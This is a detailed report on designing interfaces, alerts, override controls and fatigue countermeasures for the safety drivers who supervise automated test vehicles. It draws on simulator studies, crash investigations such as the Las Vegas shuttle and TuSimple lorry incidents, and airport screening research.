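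Projecting the information onto the windscreen, the standard reply to the distraction objection, helps less than one might expect. It keeps the driver's eyes pointed at the road, but nearly all the drivers who crashed on the Gothenburg test track had their eyes on it too. A driver can also study a green line on the windscreen without taking in the road behind it. Wang and colleagues recorded their drivers' brain and muscle activity but not where they looked, so their experiment can't show whether this happened.

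Projection also has practical limits. Head-up displays cover only part of the windscreen, which is why van den Beukel and colleagues left them out of their test. A real system also has to keep each marker aligned with its object as the driver's head moves. If a box appears half a metre to one side of a cyclist, the driver may conclude that the system has not detected the cyclist. The simulator in Guangzhou avoided this problem by drawing the markers directly onto recorded images. Some participants in the pedestrian experiment complained that the box around a pedestrian made the person harder to see.

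#### Trust

In Guangzhou, the two displays that included a path raised trust by 15 to 21 points without a significant gain in takeovers. On the Gothenburg track, only drivers who reported high trust crashed, so a display that raises trust could make drivers wait longer before they act.

Supporters of these displays argue that drivers' trust should match how well the system performs, and that drivers can only judge this if they can see what the system is doing. Kuribayashi and colleagues expect their shared display to prevent overconfidence for this reason. A display can lower trust as well as raise it, and some of their participants did lose trust in the system when it asked about pedestrians who seemed harmless to them.

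A driver's trust should fall when the display shows the car about to make a mistake. A single rating after each event, as in Guangzhou, can't measure this. The developer of a car for sale may want buyers to trust it, but the developer of a test vehicle gains nothing from the supervising driver's trust. If a new display raises trust without improving takeovers, that is a reason to remove it.

Drivers can also come to trust the display. After weeks of seeing a box around every pedestrian, a driver might start checking the boxes instead of the pavement, or assume that the car will stop for anyone with a box. In Tempe, a marker would have appeared around Herzberg while the car drove on. Drivers therefore need a rule that lets them take over sooner because of what the display shows, but never lets them wait because of it.

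### What to show in a test vehicle, and to whom

None of the experiments described here tested professional supervising drivers, and the most comprehensive one found no significant improvement in takeovers from any display. A developer should therefore show the driver very little of what the system sees and plans, and send the rest elsewhere.

| Information | Who gets it during the drive | Where |
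|---|---|---|
| Planned path and stopping point | Supervising driver | On the windscreen over the lane if the alignment is good enough, otherwise on a small display just below the driver's view of the road |
| Markers for road users in or near the path | Supervising driver | In the same place |
| All detected objects, with labels and predicted movements | Co-driver | A screen that the driver can't see |
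| Confidence levels, sensor faults and software messages | Co-driver | The same screen |
| Raw sensor data and the planner's rejected options | Nobody | The log, for engineers to study afterwards |

The driver's display has to show the plan the car is actually following. Passenger displays often smooth out flickering objects to look reassuring, but in a test vehicle this would hide errors the driver needs to see. Even a half-second lag makes the displayed plan outdated, because at 40 mph the car travels nine metres in that time. If the data stop arriving, the display should go blank immediately, because a frozen picture of a clear path is worse than no picture.

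Confidence levels belong on the co-driver's screen because they need interpretation. A driver who sees "62%" next to a cyclist still has to decide what to do, and can already see the cyclist. A co-driver has time to notice that the system recognizes cyclists inconsistently on this road and can warn the driver before the next one appears.

The co-driver's screen is useful for spotting patterns that build up over minutes, such as a sensor that has begun to miss low objects. The crew can then switch to manual driving or end the test. But the driver can't rely on the co-driver to warn of a sudden failure. If the co-driver takes two seconds to notice that an object is missing from the screen and say so, a car at 40 mph travels 36 metres before the driver starts to respond.

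A company that puts only one person in the car, as Uber did before the Tempe crash, should keep engineering data off the dashboard and record it for the engineers. If safety requires someone to watch the data during the test, the car needs a second person.

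## Alerts, override controls and re-engagement

A takeover begins when an alert, or something the driver sees, shows a need to intervene. The driver overrides the system by hand or foot, has to be sure that the override worked, and later switches the system back on. Test vehicles have crashed because of weaknesses at several of these steps. A check at the depot would have revealed some of those weaknesses.

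### Sound, vibration, speech and light

Most research on alerts concerns takeover requests. *Human-Machine Interfaces and Vehicle Automation* (Mehrotra, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviews 96 studies from 2011 to 2021. Of these, 59% concerned interfaces for Level 3 cars, so the reaction times don't apply directly to supervising drivers, who should already be watching the road, but the strengths and weaknesses of each kind of alert probably do.

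| Alert | Strength | Weakness | Best use in a test vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Reaches a driver who is looking anywhere | Annoys people; drivers can confuse one sound with another | Urgent takeovers and changes of control |
| Vibration in the seat or wheel | Reaches a driver who is looking anywhere; can indicate a side | Works only through contact; a rough road can mask it | Urgent takeovers, together with sound |
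| Speech | Can name the problem | Takes seconds to hear | Warnings with time to spare |
| Light | Can stay on without disturbing anyone; can indicate a side | Has to be within view | Showing who is driving, or where a hazard is |

Alerts that combined sight, sound and vibration worked best in the reviewed studies. People reacted to urgent combined alerts faster than to alerts of a single kind, even when they were distracted. They also found sounds and three-way combinations more annoying, and Mehrotra and colleagues cite research in which drivers ignored annoying warnings completely. A test vehicle should therefore save the full combination for when the driver must take over immediately.

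The spoken warning "Sharp curve, take over!" lasts about two seconds, long enough for a car at 40 mph to travel 36 metres. *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation* (Matsuo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which people preferred a beep with speech to a beep alone but responded no faster.

#### Explaining the reason afterwards

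Matsuo and colleagues found a better use for speech in a simulator study of 45 people aged 22 to 28. The simulated Level 3 car could not handle sharp curves or thick fog, and it gave a spoken takeover request ten seconds before reaching either. One group of 15 heard only "Take over!", and a second also heard the cause. A third heard the cause and, after re-engaging the system, a ten-second explanation that included the exact limit, such as a curve radius below 230 metres.

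After 13 drives, the car approached a sharp curve without issuing a takeover request. The system switched off at the curve, and a driver who did nothing hit the guardrail about 1.5 seconds later. Twelve of the 15 drivers who had heard explanations took over before the system switched off, compared with four and five in the other two groups. The explanation group also had the fewest collisions.

So an explanation given after one takeover can help a driver catch a later failure that comes with no alert. However, these drivers had just practised with the same two limits, and a road sign showed how sharp the curve was. Supervising drivers also have to catch failures that nobody has described yet. A co-driver could explain known weaknesses, but not five seconds after re-engagement, as in the experiment, because the driver should then be checking that the car is steering properly.

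### False alarms and missed warnings

An alarm for silent failures needs a source of information separate from the driving software, such as the Volvo collision warning that Uber had switched off in Tempe. Its designers also have to choose how much evidence should trigger it, because requiring more evidence reduces false alarms but makes the alarm miss more real failures.

When failures are rare, most alarms are false, even from an accurate monitor. Suppose a car fails to respond to an object in its way once every 2,000 miles, and a separate monitor checks ten objects a mile. The monitor then checks about 20,000 harmless objects for every real failure. The figures in the table are hypothetical.

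| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures that trigger the alarm | 95% | 80% |
| Harmless objects that trigger it | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| False alarms for each real failure | 20 | 1 |
| Chance that a given alarm is real | 4.5% | 44% |

At 100 miles a shift, the sensitive setting gives a driver one false alarm per shift and a real one about every 21 shifts. If the driver has learned to doubt the alarm and responds in time to only 70% of the real ones, the driver responds in time to about 67% of all failures (0.95 × 0.70). If the driver responds in time to 90% of real alarms at the strict setting, that share rises to 72% (0.80 × 0.90). The strict setting is then safer, although it misses four times as many failures. The sensitive setting is better only if drivers respond in time to more than about 76% of its real alarms. A company can measure that response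 rate by injecting failures on a closed track.

A driver who brakes for each false alarm also risks being hit from behind. Mehrotra and colleagues cite a study in which misleading alerts made people slower to search for hazards and more likely to overlook things in plain view.

Having the monitor check fewer objects can reduce false alarms without causing it to miss more failures, whereas changing the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. If the monitor checks only objects in the car's planned path, and those are a tenth of all objects, the sensitive setting gives two false alarms per real failure instead of 20, and almost a third of its alarms are real. However, the monitor has to get each object's position from its own sensors, or it will miss the same objects as the driving software.

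### Steering wheel, pedals and stop button

An attentive driver often overrides the system without any alert. Which control is best depends on what the car needs to do next.

| Control | What it is good for | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | Correcting a drift or going round an obstacle | A resting hand may disengage the system; a high force threshold may resist a real intervention |
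| Brake pedal | Slowing down at once, with no need to choose a direction | If braking also ends automated steering, nobody may be steering |
| Accelerator | Getting out of the way, or cancelling needless braking | A foot can press it by accident |
| Stop button | Stopping the car from a seat without pedals | It can't move the car out of danger |

#### The Las Vegas shuttle

On 8 November 2017, a Navya shuttle in Las Vegas was carrying passengers on its first day of public service. It had no steering wheel or pedals. The attendant could press an emergency stop button on the wall or drive with a hand-held controller, which also worked the horn. The NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019) describes how a lorry reversing into an alley moved towards the shuttle.

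The shuttle detected the lorry 45 metres away and slowed down as programmed. The attendant pressed the stop button when the shuttle was about three metres from the lorry and had already almost stopped. The lorry kept coming. The attendant and passengers waved, and the attendant hit the window with his palm, but 11 seconds after the shuttle stopped, the lorry's front tyre struck it. Nobody was hurt.

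The shuttle's manual controller was in a closed compartment at one end of the cabin. The attendant told investigators that he had considered driving the shuttle manually but had very little time, and that manual mode wasn't meant for emergencies, which was also company policy. The NTSB named the probable cause as the lorry driver's reversing and his expectation that the shuttle would stop far enough away. It listed the attendant's inability to take manual control as a contributing factor.

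Eleven seconds was plenty of time to sound a horn, though it might not have been enough to fetch the controller, check behind the shuttle and reverse. Keolis, which operated the shuttle, later told attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip and keep it available.

An attendant can forget a rule like this, so the depot should test it. Someone calls out "horn", "brake" and "reverse" in random order, and the attendant has to do each within a set time without leaving the normal working position. An interlock could also keep the shuttle from starting in automated mode while the controller is in its compartment.

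#### Tesla's passenger-seat monitors

Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025 with monitors in the front passenger seat, out of reach of the pedals. Passengers' videos and press reports showed buttons on the central screen for stopping in the lane and for pulling over. Monitors also often kept a hand near the button that opens the door, and reporters inferred from this that it worked as an emergency stop. Its function is therefore less certain than those of the labelled screen buttons.

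According to press reports, Tesla moved safety monitors to the driver's seat in September 2025 for trips that used motorways, where stopping in the lane is much more dangerous than on a city street.

A stop button can be enough if the car is about to hit something and the traffic behind can stop too, but it doesn't help a car that has already stopped in front of an oncoming vehicle. A touchscreen is also a poor place for an emergency control, because the person supervising has to look away from the road to find the button. If that takes 1.5 seconds, a car at 40 mph travels 27 metres before the button has any effect.

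Before such a car leaves the depot, the monitor should sit belted in the assigned seat, with hands where they normally rest, and stop the car on a random signal without looking down. The time from the signal to the first rise in brake pressure must be within the route's time budget. The company should also identify any hazards on the route that stopping can't solve. If any of these requires steering, the monitor should sit in the driver's seat.

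#### How hard the driver should have to turn the wheel

Steering systems recognise an intervention by measuring the torque, or twisting force, that the driver puts on the wheel. In the simulated car used by Matsuo and colleagues, the automation disengaged at more than 5 newton-metres (N·m). A Dutch simulator study used a threshold of 0.2 N·m. On a wheel with a 19-centimetre radius, these torques are like hanging weights of 2.7 kilograms and 110 grams from the rim.

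If the threshold for overriding the system by steering is low, a hand resting on one side of the wheel could disengage it. Drivers might then stop resting their hands there, which would slow the physical part of their response. They might also start ignoring the disengagement sound because they would hear it so often. If the threshold is high, a driver can turn the wheel gently, feel it resist and believe they have taken over while the system is still steering.

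Designers can also require the torque to last for a minimum time before it counts as an override. Waiting 0.3 seconds would filter out many bumps and brief touches, but a car at 40 mph travels another five metres in that time. The system could respond to a stronger push without waiting. To choose the values, a company needs recordings of drivers resting their hands on the wheel on rough roads, and of the same drivers swerving round a dummy on a track. The threshold has to suit the driver with the weakest swerve, not just the average driver.

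For a supervising driver whose hands are already close to the wheel, an override threshold that is slightly too low is usually safer than one that is slightly too high. The driver can steer immediately after an accidental disengagement, but resistance to an override during an emergency delays the driver's response.

### Sudden, gradual and shared handovers

An immediate full handover, as in most of the Chinese test cars, is dangerous if the driver brakes in a bend with both hands off the wheel. A car that goes straight in a bend drifts from its path by roughly *d*²/2*R*, where *d* is the distance travelled and *R* is the radius of the bend. At 80 km/h in a bend with a radius of 230 metres, the car drifts more than a metre in one second, enough to leave a typical lane.

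A gradual handover keeps the automated steering active until the driver is ready. *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes one that also teaches the driver how to steer. In the first phase, the steering wheel pushes the driver's hands in the direction the system calculates to be correct. The second phase begins once a camera shows that the driver is attentive and the driver's arms are firm enough on the wheel. The system then makes only small corrections.

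Twenty-six licensed drivers tried it on a test track at 36 km/h. They read news on a phone until a beep and a message prompted them to take over, either in a gentle bend or during a lane change. For comparison, they also took over with ordinary automated steering that faded out at a fixed rate.

| | Fading steering | Two-phase steering |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to steady control, bend | 8.0 seconds | 4.4 seconds |
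| Average time to steady control, lane change | 7.9 seconds | 4.4 seconds |

Lv and colleagues give the improvement in the bend as 51%, but their averages work out at 45%. Steering also varied less from driver to driver. Timing stopped once the driver had supplied 90 to 100% of the steering torque that the system calculated as correct and had kept this up for a second and a half, so the times don't measure how quickly people first reacted. The two-phase wheel guided drivers towards that same torque, so the test favoured it.

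The design also assumes that the system still knows where to steer. During the handover, the system's own torque is

*T*<sub>system</sub> = *T*<sub>correct</sub> − *T*<sub>driver</sub> − *T*<sub>guidance</sub>

The three torques on the car, from the system, the driver and the guidance, therefore always add up to the torque the system has calculated as correct. Suppose the system calculates 1 N·m to the left, and the driver applies 3 N·m to the right to avoid an obstacle that the system has missed. Leaving the guidance aside, the system applies 4 N·m to the left, and the car carries on towards the obstacle. A driver who keeps disagreeing with the system never meets the condition for full control. Lv and colleagues tested only announced takeovers in normal driving, where this conflict doesn't arise, but in a silent failure the design would block the supervising driver's intervention.

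#### Two ways of steering through a silent failure

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested drivers' steering when the system was wrong. In a simulator at Delft University of Technology, 24 people aged 23 to 36 overtook slower traffic on a two-way road at a fixed 50 km/h. They could steer but had no pedals. In every automated drive, the system silently steered towards a motorcyclist.

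Each participant drove four times with shared control, where the driver and the system both steered continuously, and four times with traded control. Under traded control, the driver took over steering by applying more than 0.2 N·m of torque to the wheel, and the system gradually took it back once the driver's torque had stayed below that threshold for a second.

Drivers responded sooner with shared control than with traded control, by 1.3 standard deviations, and their peak force was lower. They also kept a larger time margin to the motorcyclist, by about a third of a standard deviation. Much of the difference in response time may come from how the researchers measured it. With shared control, a response began when the driver's torque opposed the system's, which can happen as soon as the wheel moves against a hand that is holding it still, whereas with traded control it began only when the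 driver gained authority over the steering. The time margin doesn't have this problem, so its small increase is better evidence that shared control helped.

The study provides little evidence about rare failures, because each drive lasted under two minutes and contained a failure, and the researchers had warned participants that the system might cause collisions. Some participants disliked having the wheel push against them, and some found it hard to readjust after an abrupt takeover. George and colleagues point out that they built simple versions of both methods, so a better design of either could change the comparison.

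#### When the driver should get full control at once

Whether a handover should be gradual depends on whether the system is still steering correctly. If it has requested a takeover before the end of its route and the driver isn't ready, reducing its steering control over several seconds is better than releasing it suddenly in a bend. If the driver has swerved because the system is about to hit someone, the system must release the steering immediately.

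The car can't always tell these situations apart, but the driver's action is a good indication of which one it is. A firm turn of the wheel should give the driver full control at once. If the driver presses a pedal with no hands on the wheel, the car should change speed immediately but keep the automated steering on until the driver takes hold. If the automated steering has failed, the driver can still take control by turning the wheel.

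Blocking the driver's intervention may sometimes be justified. SAE's definitions allow a Level 4 system to do this if it reduces the risk of a crash. *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Karakaya, 2024) reports four studies of cars bringing themselves to a safe stop, one of which compared allowing interventions with blocking them. Drivers often wanted a different manoeuvre from the one the car had chosen, and this was the main reason they intervened. Intervening can make things worse, as it did in 2018 when a Waymo driver steered into a motorcyclist's lane.

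Blocking the driver might prevent some crashes like that in a finished vehicle with a proven safe stop. In a test vehicle, however, the safe stop is itself being tested, and blocking the driver would remove the protection against its faults. Karakaya also found that collision risk can fall when the interface helps drivers decide by giving them information about traffic in neighbouring lanes. A supervising driver could use this information and still be able to intervene.

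### Making clear who is driving

After a driver touches a control, the interface has to show what changed. If pressing the accelerator overrides only the speed, a driver may think the whole car is under manual control, or may not notice any change. Mehrotra and colleagues found that 42% of the interfaces in their review showed the mode continuously, and only 28% had features to prevent accidental activation or deactivation.

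#### The Waymo driver who dozed off

In June 2018, a Waymo minivan hit the central barrier of a motorway near the company's office in Mountain View. Quartz's *Waymo's self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep* (2018) relays a report by The Information, which cited two people familiar with the crash. The driver, who was alone, appeared to doze off after about an hour and touched the accelerator, which switched off the automated driving. A bell signalled manual mode, and another audio alert followed, but he didn't respond to either. The impact roused him. He was unhurt, and no other vehicle was involved.

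In a statement quoted in Leftlane News' *Waymo driver falls asleep, crashes car* (2018), Waymo acknowledged that the driver had disengaged the automated mode and let the vehicle drift out of its lane. The other details, about the driver falling asleep, the pedal and the alerts, come from The Information's sources. After the crash, Waymo put two drivers in each car on night shifts.

The bell rang when it should have, but it didn't help because the car gave up control to someone who couldn't take it. A two-metre-wide car centred in a 3.7-metre lane has 85 centimetres to spare on each side. At 65 mph and one degree off course, it crosses the line in less than two seconds. Even a driver who woke at the first sound would have had trouble taking the wheel in time.

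Pressing the accelerator should therefore never leave a moving car with neither the driver nor the system steering. In the simulated car used by Matsuo and colleagues, pressing the accelerator overrode only the speed control, while braking or firm steering switched off the whole system. With that arrangement, the Waymo minivan would have kept steering itself.

Technicians can test the accelerator override at the depot with the driven wheels off the ground or at walking pace in the yard. They engage the system, keep their hands off the wheel and press the accelerator. The automated steering has to stay on, and the interface has to show that the driver has overridden the speed control. If nobody takes the wheel or releases the pedal within a few seconds, the car should ignore the pedal and begin a controlled stop.

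#### A status light and two sounds

A light near the driver's line of sight should always show whether the system is steering and whether it is controlling the speed. The light should take its signal from the steering and brakes, not from the button, because pressing the button doesn't guarantee that the system has engaged or disengaged. Engagement and disengagement need clearly different sounds, and neither should resemble a hazard alarm. If there is a co-driver, the driver can also say "manual" or "automatic" after each change, and the co-driver can check this against the light.

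Technicians should test the display by switching the system on and off in every possible way, and by turning the wheel to just below the override threshold. The light must not show manual steering until the system has stopped steering.

### Switching the system back on

Re-engagement is seldom urgent. Participants in the study by Matsuo and colleagues could choose when to switch the system back on, and on average they did so 35 to 38 seconds after taking over. A few seconds of checks would have added little to that delay. An interlock, which blocks an action until certain conditions are met, can enforce those checks.

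#### The TuSimple lorry

In April 2022, a lorry that TuSimple was testing with two people on board suddenly swerved left on a motorway near Tucson, Arizona, and hit a concrete barrier. The Wall Street Journal, which had seen an internal company report, wrote in August that someone in the cab had engaged the system before restarting it properly. The lorry then reportedly carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old. A lorry travelling at 65 mph covers more than four kilometres in that time, so the command was meant for a different stretch of road.

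TuSimple attributed the crash to human error and said it had added an automatic system check. But a crew member can make this error only if the system accepts the request to engage, and a command that old shouldn't reach the steering whatever the crew does. The steering controller can prevent this by checking each command's time stamp and rejecting any command older than a fraction of a second.

Technicians can reproduce the fault safely with the lorry parked and its front wheels on turntables. They store a turn command, disengage the system, wait three minutes and re-engage it. The wheels must not follow the old command. They then restart one of the driving computers and try to engage the system before it is ready. The interlock must prevent this.

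#### Conditions for re-engagement

The Navya shuttle needed two buttons on the controller, pressed together, to return to automated mode. That makes an accidental restart less likely, but it doesn't establish that the system is ready. A fuller interlock would also require all of the following:

- Every driving computer and sensor has passed its self-check since the last restart.
- The system has worked out a new path from the vehicle's current position.
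- The steering angle it is about to command is close to the present one, so that the wheel won't jerk.
- The driver is holding the wheel and has a foot near the brake.

If any condition fails, the display should name it. Otherwise drivers will probably press the buttons again and again until the system engages.

The system must also never re-engage just because the driver has relaxed. In the traded-control drives at Delft, the system began to take back the steering after a second of light pressure on the wheel. On a road, a driver who had just swerved round a cyclist and was holding the wheel steady could lose control to the software that had missed the cyclist. After an intervention, the system should stay off until the driver deliberately switches it on. The driver should then keep both hands on the wheel until the car has followed a bend or slowed for traffic by itself.

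## Keeping the driver attentive over a shift

Once the system is back on, a supervising driver may go for hours without needing to touch the controls. Alarms and override controls are of little use if the driver is asleep or inattentive when something goes wrong. Companies therefore use other measures alongside the interface that each address a different part of the problem.

| Measure | What it does best | Where it falls short |
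|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Catches closed eyes and long looks away within seconds | Can't tell whether drivers understand what they are looking at |
| Second crew member | Handles notes and screens; can speak up about a phone or a yawn | Also gets tired; each person may leave the watching to the other |
| Shift limits and breaks | Interrupt the decline in attention over time | Leave dangerous failures as rare and unexpected as before |
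| Spoken commentary | Makes the driver predict what will happen next | Tiring to keep up |
| Small interactive tasks | Give the driver something to do, and reveal when answers stop | Can distract from the road; the benefit soon fades |
| Injected failures | Give practice at events that drivers hardly ever meet | Dangerous on public roads; drivers may learn to spot the staging |

### What a camera can tell about attention

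Most driver monitoring systems use a small camera facing the driver, with an infrared light for night. Software finds the eyes and eyelids in each picture and works out which way the head and eyes are pointing. It compares that direction with a map of the cabin, which might include the windscreen, the mirrors, the centre screen and the driver's lap. A timer runs while the driver looks anywhere that doesn't count as watching the road, and another runs while the eyes are closed. If sunglasses hide the eyes, the software relies on posture. A head bent forward for several seconds suggests a phone, and a head that sinks and jerks up again suggests sleep.

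Some systems have no camera and judge attention by how well the driver keeps in lane or whether a hand is on the wheel. Lane keeping doesn't measure the driver's attention while the ADS is steering, and a driver can fall asleep with a hand on the wheel.

A limit on the length of each look away from the road is easy to get around, even unintentionally. A driver who reads a phone for two seconds in every six never exceeds a three-second limit but looks away for ten seconds of every 30. An additional limit of six seconds in total over any 30 would catch this. Mirror checks shouldn't count towards either limit, because drivers need them to know whether they have room to brake or swerve.

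Neither limit helps with drivers like those in Gothenburg who crashed while looking straight ahead. A monitor could also look for slower changes in gaze, such as a driver checking fewer side streets and mirrors than at the start of the shift. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of baggage-screening research, reports that people look at fewer objects in each picture when targets are rare, which gives some reason to expect a similar change in drivers. A company would still have to test whether this change predicts that its own drivers will miss failures.

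Trent Victor, who led the Gothenburg experiment, co-wrote *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* with other Waymo researchers (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, 2022). The paper recommends that companies judge whether a driver understands the need to act, as well as where the driver's eyes and hands are. But the monitoring it describes relies mainly on visible signs of sleepiness, which are much easier to measure.

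### Waymo's framework for managing fatigue

In 2012 and 2013, Waymo, then Google's self-driving car project, let employees who hadn't helped develop its system try it on motorways. They had two hours of training and knew that the system was experimental, that they had to watch it and that cameras were filming them. Some still fell asleep at the wheel for long periods, and some used phones and other devices extensively. Every participant was clearly inattentive at least once.

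Favaro and colleagues report incautious behaviour in 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes, compared with 11% of those shorter than 15 minutes. Longer sessions offer more opportunities for a lapse, which accounts for some of the difference. But if the risk stayed at 11% per 15 minutes, only about 37% of hour-long sessions would include a lapse. Unless the long sessions lasted around two hours, people probably became less careful as they went on.

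The framework that followed contains 20 countermeasures. Favaro and colleagues present many of them as recommendations to other developers and to the firms that employ the drivers, so the framework isn't a full record of what Waymo's crews do.

#### Preventing fatigue

Some fatigue comes from poor sleep and some from the work itself. A short break may relieve fatigue from the work but can't make up for poor sleep, so prevention starts before the shift. Drivers learn the causes and early signs of fatigue. If their starting times have to change, Favaro and colleagues advise moving them gradually later, for example by two hours a day, because moving them earlier disrupts sleep more.

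When drivers begin or resume supervising, they rate on a nine-point scale how sleepy they have felt in the last five minutes. If the rating is six or above, they should consider a break and then fill in the survey again. Favaro and colleagues don't want employers to use these ratings to assess performance, since drivers would then have a reason to claim to be more alert than they are.

They also question industry guidance that drivers of late-stage prototypes may need less specialised training. A better system gives the driver less to do, which may increase the risk of fatigue. Koopman and Osyk's argument for stricter supervision as a system matures also supports keeping the specialised training.

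#### Detecting it and responding

If the camera system detects fatigue or distraction, it can alert the driver with a tone, a vibrating seat and a flashing light. It also sends the video to several trained people elsewhere, who each rate the driver's drowsiness on a five-level scale. Face rubbing and restlessness count as moderate drowsiness. Eyes that stay closed for two seconds or more indicate severe drowsiness, and closures of more than four seconds suggest that the driver is falling asleep.

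The raters also make routine checks on all drivers, and they can't tell these from the cases the camera has flagged. Otherwise they might see signs of sleepiness because they expected them. If a rater gives a high score during a routine check, a supervisor should act at once while other raters review the video. The supervisor can suggest a break with exercise or conversation, or arrange for someone to collect both driver and car.

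A remote supervisor is too slow to deal with the first few seconds of sleep. If it takes 30 seconds to open the video, judge it and contact the driver, a car at 40 mph travels more than half a kilometre. The cabin alert has to wake the driver by itself. If it doesn't, the car should begin a controlled stop without waiting for permission. Braking gently from 40 mph takes about nine seconds and 80 metres. The stop relies on software under test, but the car already relies on that software while the driver is asleep, and stopping limits how long this lasts. On a motorway, the car should try to reach the hard shoulder or an exit first.

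#### What Waymo has shown

The only results in the framework are the figures from 2012 and 2013, which describe the problem. Favaro and colleagues don't report whether drivers became less drowsy or missed fewer failures after Waymo introduced any of the measures. They acknowledge that most research on such measures concerns other kinds of work, so they recommend several overlapping measures, which is reasonable when nobody knows which will work. But a company that introduces them all at once will struggle to learn which are worth keeping.

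### Small tasks and spoken commentary

Waymo's researchers concluded from years of road testing that prevention and monitoring weren't enough, and added small tasks to keep the driver's mind active. For example, the car might ask about current driving conditions, and the driver would answer by pressing a particular button on the steering wheel. The car asks a question when the driver hasn't otherwise interacted with it for some time or distance. It can vary the timing so that experienced drivers don't learn the pattern, and ask more often if a driver has recently missed answers.

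One missed answer can trigger another question, and a second missed answer can lead to an alert, a video check or a call from support staff. If the answers suggest severe fatigue, the response may be to pull the car over. Drivers must always be free to ignore a question when they need to focus on traffic.

These questions are a poor way to detect sleep. If the car asks one every five minutes, the next question comes an average of two and a half minutes after a driver dozes off. They are more useful for a driver whose eyes are open but whose mind has wandered, provided that answering requires watching the road, as with "Is there a cyclist behind us?" but not "Is it raining?" Unrelated puzzles could do harm, since the people in Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment monitored automation less well when they had other work. Favaro and colleagues also cite research in which such tasks increased alertness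 only briefly.

Spoken commentary needs no extra equipment. The driver names a hazard, what it might do and what the car should do about it: "Van on the left, the door could open, we should move over by the lamp post." If the car reaches the lamp post without moving over, the driver has already decided to act at that point. In principle, this counters the habit of waiting to see what the car does, which a gaze alarm can't do.

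*Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) tested a related idea with participants who rode in an automated vehicle for seven three-minute laps of a dull test track. On the sixth lap, a conversational agent built on a large language model started a two-minute dialogue that prompted them to observe and comment on their surroundings. The participants were acting as Level 3 users, so even if the conversation makes people more alert, it may not help a supervising driver catch a silent failure. Two-minute conversations are still a practical starting point, because commenting for a whole shift would be exhausting.

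### A second person in the car

Waymo's researchers caution against relying on a co-driver to notice fatigue. The co-driver sits to one side, without a clear view of the driver's face, and may be busy with other work. Drivers told Waymo that they took pride in not looking tired and were reluctant to report colleagues they felt close to. They also timed their breaks to suit each other and tended to assume all was well until the other person spoke up.

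Favaro and colleagues don't say how common any of this was, and Waymo saves money whenever it sends out one person instead of two. But an experiment supports their concern. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants cross-checked an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Those who worked in pairs and expected only the team to be evaluated each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, a drop in effort that psychologists call social loafing. Even the combined results of both partners were no better than those of one person working alone.

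Suppose, for illustration, that one person working alone catches 80% of failures and misses 20%. Two equally good people whose mistakes are unrelated would together miss 4%. If each caught a quarter fewer failures because the other was there, they would together miss 16%, losing most of the benefit of adding a second person.

Pairs who expected individual feedback didn't have this problem. Each person did about as well as someone working alone, so the team did better. A company should therefore give the driver and co-driver separate duties and discuss each person's work after the drive. The loss of effort might be larger over a working day than in an experiment. *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* (Robohub) describes a similar loss among people who inspected circuit boards for 90 minutes after a robot had checked them. In it, the researcher Onnasch says she expects much greater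 losses in long, routine shifts with little feedback.

A second person can take notes, and an experienced one can also teach a new driver. Favaro and colleagues recommend that new drivers work in pairs before they drive alone. But a company shouldn't halve its estimate of missed failures just because it has put a second person in the car.

### How long to drive between breaks

Airport screeners, who search X-ray images of bags for weapons, work in much shorter stretches than most drivers. European rules limit them to 20 minutes of continuous screening. CASRA (2023), a security research centre, reported on screeners who examined images for up to an hour. It concluded that 30 to 40 minutes seemed feasible if screeners could stop early when their concentration faded.

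*Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) describes an hour-long simulated screening session in which some screeners took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes and others worked straight through. The breaks reduced distress but didn't affect performance, which did not fall in either group.

These results seem to conflict with the experiment by Greenlee and colleagues, in which drivers began to miss more hazards within 40 minutes. One likely reason is that a screener has to decide about every bag, while a supervising driver can go for an hour without making any visible decision, so the driver's attention can drift uninterrupted. Screening results are therefore a weak argument for long turns at the wheel.

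Breaks also reduce the distance a company can cover. A ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of driving takes up a third of the shift, and one after every 50 minutes takes up a sixth. The Chinese drivers Chu and colleagues interviewed took regular breaks and typically drove for no more than an hour at a time. A company without data of its own could start with turns of 30 to 40 minutes and let drivers stop sooner without having to give a reason. Two qualified drivers can swap seats between turns, but both also need time out of the car, because a co-driver isn't resting.

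### False threats in airport X-rays

Even with breaks, drivers rarely see a dangerous failure. Airport screeners have the same difficulty. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that real threats turn up in well under 1% of bags. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds fake threats to images of real bags.

While a screener examines an X-ray of a passenger's bag, the machine may insert a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb. When the screener presses a button to report a suspected threat, the machine immediately shows whether the threat was false. If it was, the machine removes the image and the screener examines the bag again. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag. If the screener overlooks a false threat, the machine displays a message about the miss, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image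 Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence. It analyses 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. About one bag in 34 contained a false threat. The paper compares the results with covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

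Screeners who caught more false threats also did better in the covert tests. The average pass rate was 79%. A screener whose detection rate for false threats was one standard deviation above average had about one and a half times the odds of passing, which corresponds to a pass rate of roughly 85%.

This is good evidence that false threats measure something real, but not that they make screeners better, because every screener in the study saw them. Screeners' detection of false threats improved over the four years, perhaps because of experience and training or because they came to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners found about a third of such images unrealistic. They also warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the machine indicates that it contains no false threat.

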